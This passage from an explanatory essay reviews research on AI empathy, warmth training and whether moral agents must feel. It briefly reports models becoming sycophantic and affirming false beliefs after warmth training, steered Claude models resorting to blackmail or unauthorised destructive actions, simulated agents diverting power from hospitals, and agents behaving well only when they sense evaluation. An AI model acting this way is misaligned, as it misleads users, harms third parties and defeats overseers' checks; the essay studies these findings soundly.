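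The label's effect also depended on which part of empathy a reply expressed. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, written at a co-author's institute, explains that the label made almost no difference to the ratings of replies that emphasised understanding, but lowered the ratings of those that emphasised shared feeling or care. This makes sense because a machine can show that it has understood a problem by describing it accurately, but cannot show in the same way that it shares a feeling.

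The two lines of research are compatible. In the third study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, telling readers who had written each reply reduced the AI's lead over the crisis volunteers by more than half, from 0.83 points to 0.38.

People also tend to choose human empathy when they have the option. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful events, such as arriving to see their father and finding that he had died. For each event, they drew a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". They chose the human deck more often, but rated the AI's replies as better and said these made them feel more heard. In the fourth study, participants used their own experiences instead of imagined ones.

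Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, but the study's design may explain part of it. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who like AI supplied more of the ratings for AI replies. Choosing the less polished reply can also be reasonable. Some participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues preferred to wait so that a person would read about their experience, even if that person did not reply. They wanted someone to know what had happened to them, and better wording could not give them that.

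### Emotional displays and moral decisions

An agent's display of emotion can also affect what people think they ought to do. In *Anger Speaks Louder?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 147 people completed an experiment with four dilemmas. One was whether to pay a ransom to a guerrilla group, which would save a hostage but fund further violence. Participants said whether the act was acceptable and how certain they were. An AI assistant then argued against their choice, and they answered again.

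The assistant's words were the same for everyone who had made the same choice. For one group, they appeared in an animated chat balloon that expressed anger, for another in one that expressed sadness, and for the rest in a plain balloon. The researchers measured how far each person's certainty moved away from the first answer:

shift = (−1)ⁿ × (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the certainty ratings before and after, from −3 to 3, and *n* is 0 if the person first called the act acceptable and 1 if not. The average shift was 0.81 with the angry balloon, 0.45 with the sad one and 0.34 with the plain one. Only the shift with the angry balloon differed reliably from the shift with the plain one. Between 9% and 18% of people changed their decision, depending on the dilemma.

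The extra shift is less than half a point out of a possible 6, but it is notable because the angry balloon gave people no new reason to change their minds. The assistant opposed every first answer, so the animation weakened good decisions as readily as bad ones. The displays did not make people trust the assistant more, feel closer to it or find it more sympathetic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that angry agents could make people less rigid, but that companies could also use them to intimidate customers.

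Participants were also poor judges of how the display affected them. Men said the angry balloon influenced their moral thinking more than the sad one did, while women said the sad balloon influenced theirs more than the plain one did. Yet the shift in certainty followed the same pattern in men and women. An agent's anger may therefore influence people without their noticing.

A robot's display of emotion can be useful when it gives people accurate information. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen planned a robot for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can freeze the muscles of the face, so caregivers may wrongly think a patient is cold or apathetic. The robot would work out what the patient feels and convey it through words, posture and distance. It would calculate how strongly to respond with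 Arkin's earlier formula for guilt, replacing the harm done with how strongly the situation calls for empathy. The formula determines only how much empathy the robot shows, not what the patient feels, so the robot also needs a model of the patient's mind. If that model is wrong, the robot will misrepresent the patient. Arkin and colleagues reported no results, and they warned that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines.

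### Warmth and accuracy

An agent that aims to make people feel good may avoid telling them they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for warmth has this effect. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

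The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above any of these averages. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is probably flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

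Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. Warmth training therefore seems to have changed how most of the models treat users more than what they know. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that activating "loving" and "calm" made Claude more sycophantic.

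Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters. One version of the training used the original replies and another used warm rewrites. The table gives the results for two of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had also used:

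| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions: Llama | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Common misconceptions: Qwen | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Common misconceptions: DeepSeek | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| General knowledge: Llama | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| General knowledge: Qwen | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| General knowledge: DeepSeek | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training on the original replies lowered all of these scores. Training on warm replies instead did not lower the scores on misconceptions any further. On general knowledge, two of the models lost another 4 points with warm replies, but the third did better with them than with the originals. Much of the damage to these small models must therefore have come from the conversations themselves, which are not much like test questions.

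A further experiment by Shi and colleagues is less favourable to warmth. They used a smaller set of training examples that resembled the tests, with replies written either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to the task, such as firm for users who want agreement and warm for users in distress. One test measures honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Warm training lowered this score in all three models, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. The models trained with varied tones scored 42%, 51% and 62%. No models were trained with a neutral tone throughout, so the firm replies may have raised the scores as much as the warm ones lowered them.

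The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on larger models, which seem to withstand further training better. In those models, the gap between the warm and cold versions remains the best evidence that warmth itself harms performance. All of these models are now old, and developers of current ones use more elaborate training. This harm also doesn't look inevitable. When Shi and colleagues merely instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it did better than with any of their other instructions.

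Warmth is also separate from agreement. A good friend can be kind to Max about his hunger and still tell him not to steal the candy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms users' views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. Both have the same instructions on tone, so friendlier wording cannot explain the effect described in the title.

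### Whether simulated empathy deceives people

Even an accurate and kind reply may seem dishonest if nobody is behind it who cares. O'Driscoll and Dechant, in *Processed Empathy*, argue that companion apps imitate emotional responses while remaining incapable of genuine care, and so exploit people's vulnerability. Written out in steps, the objection is:

1. A message such as "I'm so sorry, I'm here for you" presents its author as someone who shares the reader's feelings or cares about the reader.
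2. The AI that produces the message does neither.
3. So the message gives the reader a false belief about something that matters to them.
4. It is wrong to comfort people by giving them such beliefs without their consent.
5. So it is wrong to comfort people with simulated empathy.

Most researchers in this field would accept step 2 if caring requires feeling. If caring requires only that a system give weight to the reader's good, some systems might qualify as caring. Whether a moral agent needs real feeling is also disputed.

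The usual reply to step 3 is that a reader who knows that a machine wrote the message need not form any false belief, much as people cry at films without thinking that the actors have died. There is some evidence that people can benefit even when they know they are talking to a machine. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people received accurately labelled replies to their own problems and felt equally heard by the AI and by a human. In another, people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes whether they believed they were talking to a person or to a machine. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including the empathy critic Bloom, argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that simulated empathy could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls, and that AI can provide it without people's biases.

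This reply applies only to people who understand what they are talking to and keep it in mind. A label at the start of a conversation may not have much effect on a lonely teenager three months later. A company that relies on the reply also cannot design its product to make users forget that they are talking to an AI. Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo, but this comparison can also be used against AI empathy, since doctors have often given placebos by deceiving the patient.

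A designer can also avoid the problem at step 1 by having the agent show understanding without claiming to share the person's feelings, as in "You had told everyone about the paper, so the rejection must be embarrassing as well as disappointing." The studies by Rubin and colleagues suggest that little would be lost, because a message that emphasises understanding keeps nearly all of its value when people know that an AI wrote it. Messages that emphasise shared feeling and care lose more value, and these are the messages that are deceptive according to the objection.

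Even an honest chatbot may not leave people better off in the long run. When Mary comforts Max, she spends time and effort on him, and each learns that they can turn to the other later. A chatbot gives up nothing to comfort Max and will never need comfort in return. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Desmond Ong worried that people who always turn to AI may not develop the skills to handle problems themselves.

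Ong prefers uses that support relationships between people. In one study, volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages, and readers often rated the results as more empathic than messages the volunteers had written alone. A volunteer who sends such a message can mean it, so the objection at step 2 does not apply. But in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people who suspected that AI had helped write a human's reply found it less empathic, although Zhao found no clear sign of this in the smaller replication.

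## Whether a moral agent must feel

Some philosophers think a machine that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent, meaning an agent that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. They argue that a machine that made moral choices without feeling anything would resemble a psychopath.

### The psychopath argument

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, set out the argument in 2010. It has five steps:

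1. A full moral agent needs emotions.
2. Having emotions requires consciousness, mental states and feelings.
3. Robots have none of these.
4. So robots cannot be full moral agents, and can at most follow rules.
5. A robot that follows rules without emotions is like a psychopath, and therefore dangerous.

In a later paper, *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), Coeckelbergh applies this to war. He argues that autonomous military robots without emotions would lack true moral capacity and would be a great moral threat.

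Step 1 is too strong if it concerns moral judgement, since people with badly damaged social emotions still make most moral judgements normally. But a moral agent also has to act on its judgements and answer for what it does, and it might need emotions for that.

Step 2 depends on what emotions are. Coeckelbergh draws on Martha Nussbaum, who regards emotions as judgements that something outside a person's control matters greatly to how well their life goes. If she is right, a machine might have an emotion without feeling anything, but it would need a life that could go well or badly.

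Step 3 is harder to accept now than it was in 2010, because language models contain representations of emotion that affect their choices. These representations may count as mental states, although they are not evidence that the models feel anything. Coeckelbergh also doubted that anyone could establish whether a robot meets the conditions. Step 4 is also outdated, because language models learn much of their behaviour from examples rather than only following rules that a programmer wrote.

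The comparison in step 5 leaves out that psychopaths are dangerous partly because they want things for themselves, such as money or excitement, and feel little guilt about how they get them. A robot may lack the guilt without having the wants. Max steals the candy if a programmer removes his self-reproach, but if he didn't want candy, he would leave it alone either way. A capable machine with an ambitious goal is more like a psychopath, because harming people may help it reach the goal. Emotion could restrain such a machine, but so could fixed prohibitions or human supervision.

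Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose work Coeckelbergh uses, point out that rules conflict and that applying them can take an enormous amount of information about the situation. Emotions might help a robot see which rule matters most, but training on many examples might also help.

### Judging by appearances

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) argues that people can ascribe moral agency and responsibility to robots that appear sufficiently human. He observes that people already blame one another without inspecting anyone's mind. In court, people cannot find out whether a murderer had free will at the moment of the crime, so they reconstruct what happened, imagine themselves in the positions of the murderer and the victim, and decide by how the murderer appears. People also treat their dogs as if the dogs had thoughts and a will. Coeckelbergh calls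 the agency and responsibility that people ascribe in this way "virtual".

He therefore suggests building robots that learn to appear to have emotions. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* he asks that a robot's emotional responses be appropriate to the social setting, and is willing to drop the demand that they be authentic. People and robots would have to learn together which responses are appropriate.

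People have only appearances to go on, but they usually treat them as evidence of what someone thinks or feels. Suppose a judge gives a thief a lighter sentence because he wept in court, then learns that he had rehearsed the tears. She will think she made a mistake, because she took the tears as a sign of remorse. Coeckelbergh accepts that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. If the more adequate ones come closer to what the criminal thought, then the mind still matters.

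Tears are fairly good evidence of sadness in people, but weaker evidence in robots, because a designer can add tears to any robot. Novelli, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Ethics*, accepts that nobody has direct evidence of any mind except their own, and proposes a framework for using an AI's behaviour as evidence of what it feels. Novelli applies the approach to psychopathy. A psychopath may fake remorse briefly in court but would find it harder to fake for years, so a long record of behaviour should count for more than a single display.

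### Two agents that choose alike

Suppose two robots, Ida and Leo, make the same choices. Both want Mary's candy and ask her for it. If either had stolen the candy, it would have apologised and bought her another. Ida would also have suffered for doing wrong, whereas Leo would have felt nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures like Leo, who act exactly as people do but would feel no guilt about killing someone or joy at saving a life.

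A utilitarian who judges the robots by their results has no reason to prefer Ida. Leo may even be slightly better, because a theft by him would hurt only Mary, while a theft by Ida would hurt Ida as well.

Kantians ask whether an agent acts from a moral principle or only happens to do what the principle requires. Kant thought that a man who helps others out of duty, without any sympathy for them, shows moral worth, so Leo's lack of guilt would not disqualify him as a moral agent. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor believes that robots may someday act from ethical principles in this sense, at least in limited situations.

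Véliz also discusses Kant's idea that moral agents govern themselves, but denies that an unfeeling machine could do so. Véliz argues that if a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them, the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help. The robot does not know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. An algorithm can keep a list of "values" with numbers for their importance, as Max does with a weight of 1.1 for honesty, but in Véliz's view it cannot value anything.

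Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. This no longer fits language models well, since a good argument can change their answers. Véliz could reply that a model can respond to an argument without caring about what is at stake. The claim that understanding pain requires having felt it also needs narrowing. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. But they have felt grief and fear, so their case doesn't show that someone without any feelings could understand harm.

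Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent that had never felt anything could still be a moral agent. Semler says a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. On the usual account, action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often come with no feeling. For example, a person might take her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe this. A person can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

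These examples make it plausible that Leo can act intentionally. They are weaker evidence about an agent that has never been conscious, because Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people who have some unfelt beliefs and desires. A belief about Switzerland is also not the kind that Véliz thinks requires feeling. The belief that it would be cruel to take Mary's candy is a harder case, because someone who had never minded anything might not fully grasp what "cruel" means.

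Functionalists hold that a state counts as guilt because of its causal role, so they would ask how similar Ida and Leo are. Besides producing an apology, guilt makes people go over what they did, notice the victim's reaction and lose interest in other things. If nothing in Leo has these effects, he will probably choose differently from Ida sooner or later, perhaps when an apology would harm his interests and nobody is watching. If something in him has all of them, some functionalists would say that he suffers too, so the case is impossible as described. Others, including Semler, would allow that the feeling could be missing but deny that a moral agent needs it.

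### Virtue and right feeling

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, take a position that favours Ida. Following Aristotle, they hold that a virtuous agent performs the right actions, with the right feelings and in the right way. In their example, a child is pushed out of the path of a vehicle by a person, a robot, or a stone that happens to be rolling down a mountain. They allow that a robot trained to protect children's lives in general acts more like the person than like the stone, but they argue that it behaves virtuously without being virtuous.

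Aristotle distinguished virtue from self-control. A self-controlled person does the right thing against their inclinations and finds it painful, while a virtuous person takes pleasure in it. Leo feels neither the pain nor the pleasure, so he has neither self-control nor virtue in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle thought a good person would be ashamed of doing wrong, but he did not count shame as a virtue, because a good person would not willingly do anything shameful. On his account, Ida's virtue would depend on how she feels when she leaves the candy alone, not on the suffering she would feel after a theft.

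Constantinescu and Crisp expect critics to call the demand for feeling too human-centred, so they set it aside and argue that robots would still not be virtuous. A virtuous agent needs a firm character, which shows only over a whole life. It also needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, which people acquire through experience. No textbook or collection of human answers contains all the ethical truths a program would need to learn. They conclude that artificial agents are more like "artificial psychopaths" because they lack moral motivation.

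This part of their case is less convincing. People learn from examples, correction and experience, not from a complete set of ethical truths, and developers train AI systems in a broadly similar way. Constantinescu and Crisp reply that such systems are only trained, as a dog is, and that becoming virtuous requires an "inner dimension" that machines cannot acquire. But this seems to bring back the requirement they had set aside. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues more directly that artificial agents cannot act for the right reasons because they lack conscious experience.

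Ohlhorst proposes in *Virtues for AI* that AI systems should have virtues of their own, because their structure and abilities are so unlike people's. Leo's honesty could then count as an artificial virtue if he stayed honest under pressure, whether or not he enjoyed being honest.

### Stakes, continuity and a self

Zare agrees that current language models have no character, but asks what designers would have to build for a machine to have one. Zare proposes three conditions, and consciousness is not among them:

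- The agent regulates something that affects whether it can keep working, such as its battery, and changes in this alter what it attends to and does.
- What happens to the agent has lasting effects on how it evaluates later situations. A stored record that it can look up is not enough.
- The agent has a self-model that keeps track of its abilities, history and commitments, and this persists from one situation to the next.

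Zare argues that a message saying "battery low" can't play the same role as a real battery, because a language model can ignore or contradict the message but can't keep running once the battery is empty. This answers a functionalist who might ask why the agent needs a battery at all. A strict limit on how often an agent can use its tools would also give it something to lose, even without a body, provided that the limit is enforced and not merely described.

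Arkin and Ulam's military robot goes a small way towards meeting these conditions. Its guilt total lasts for a whole mission, and it loses the use of its weapons if the total is high. But it has no self-model that connects the guilt with any commitment of its own.

Having something to lose does not make an agent care about anyone else. In DECIDE-SIM, when Gemini's agents were short of power, they more often took it from the grid that supplied hospitals. Zare accepts that an agent concerned with its own survival can be dangerous, and that an architecture capable of virtue is also capable of vice. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) had proposed different requirements for a moral agent: a body, adaptive learning, empathy in action and a tendency to pursue the good. The last requirement rules out a vicious agent but is the hardest to specify.

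Zare's conditions do not separate Ida from Leo, because an agent might meet all three without suffering. Zare would instead ask why the two choose alike. Ida might ask for the candy because she represents honesty as important, while Leo might ask only when he detects signs that someone is evaluating him. To find out, Zare proposes temporarily disturbing an agent's internal activity, then checking whether the agent returns to appropriate behaviour without being reminded of its instructions. The experimenter would compare the agent with a system that behaved identically before the disturbance but had acquired the behaviour differently. A strong recovery would show that the agent's disposition is stable, but a cruel disposition could be just as stable.

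### Doing without fear and rage

A machine without emotions also lacks those that lead people to do wrong, such as fear and anger. A frightened soldier may shoot a civilian who reaches into a pocket, and an angry one may take revenge for a dead friend. But Coeckelbergh thinks unemotional robots would be more dangerous in war because people use emotions to make moral distinctions, such as noticing that the civilian is terrified.

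These worries concern different emotions, so a designer could try to leave out rage and keep guilt and concern. Arkin and Ulam's robot has a guilt variable but nothing corresponding to anger. The effect of leaving out an emotion is harder to predict in a language model, since steering Claude models towards calm made blackmail rarer but unauthorised destructive actions more common. A robot with nothing like fear could be similarly reckless.

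Constantinescu and Crisp grant that it seems an advantage that AI systems are never moody or vengeful, but they object that a system without such states cannot act from a virtuous character either. An agent capable of virtue must also be capable of choosing badly, and they ask whether people are ready to deal with vicious robots. Someone who mainly wants Mary to keep her candy may reasonably prefer an agent that reliably leaves it alone, even if the agent deserves no moral credit.

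A designer who builds Ida creates a being that can suffer. If Ida chooses exactly as Leo does, her capacity to suffer protects nobody. The designer would have a reason to include it only if it made Ida behave better in some situation, or if full moral agency were worth having for its own sake.

### Blaming a machine

Suppose both robots steal the candy after all. One purpose of blame is to change behaviour, and a developer could correct either robot. Blame can also make wrongdoers feel bad about what they did, but this would work only on Ida. Coeckelbergh cites the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who thinks punishment is possible only if it can produce an unpleasant mental state. Coeckelbergh himself proposes that virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and virtual punishment. Véliz points out that if machines are not moral agents, somebody else must take responsibility for what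 they do. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can properly take the blame.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people would blame a machine. They use "guilty mind" in the legal sense of knowing about a harm or wanting it, rather than feeling guilty afterwards. In their story, Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

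Participants thought the act was wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution but not otherwise, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They ascribed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the person. Stuart and Kneer also offered the weaker statement that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but participants did not prefer it for the robot.

Blame was different. Participants blamed the company about as much as the person, but they blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. In the versions where Jarvis knew about the pollution, they even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people start looking for a responsible human once somebody has been hurt. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because it only just reached statistical significance, there were about 43 people per version, and the researchers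 made many comparisons. Stuart and Kneer also note that Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for certain costly decisions.

The robot in the story showed no emotion, so people can ascribe a guilty mind to a machine without any appearance of feeling. The robot's human name and the word "his" may have encouraged them. Participants also blamed a company like a person, though a company has no feelings of its own. But as Semler observes, a company consists of conscious people, and some of them could feel guilty about the groundwater. The robot contains no one who could feel guilty, which may be another reason participants blamed it less.

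These results describe how people blame robots, but people may be wrong to do so. Zare warns that even an agent with a stable emotional character would not automatically deserve praise or blame. The results still matter to developers who want to use people's blame as training feedback. If the reversal is real, people would criticize a robot less when its choices hurt someone than when it got lucky, and Stuart and Kneer warn that the robot might learn to take greater risks. They also expect companies to try to shift responsibility onto their machines. If Mary blames only Leo for stealing her candy, she may never ask the company that built him why he wanted it.
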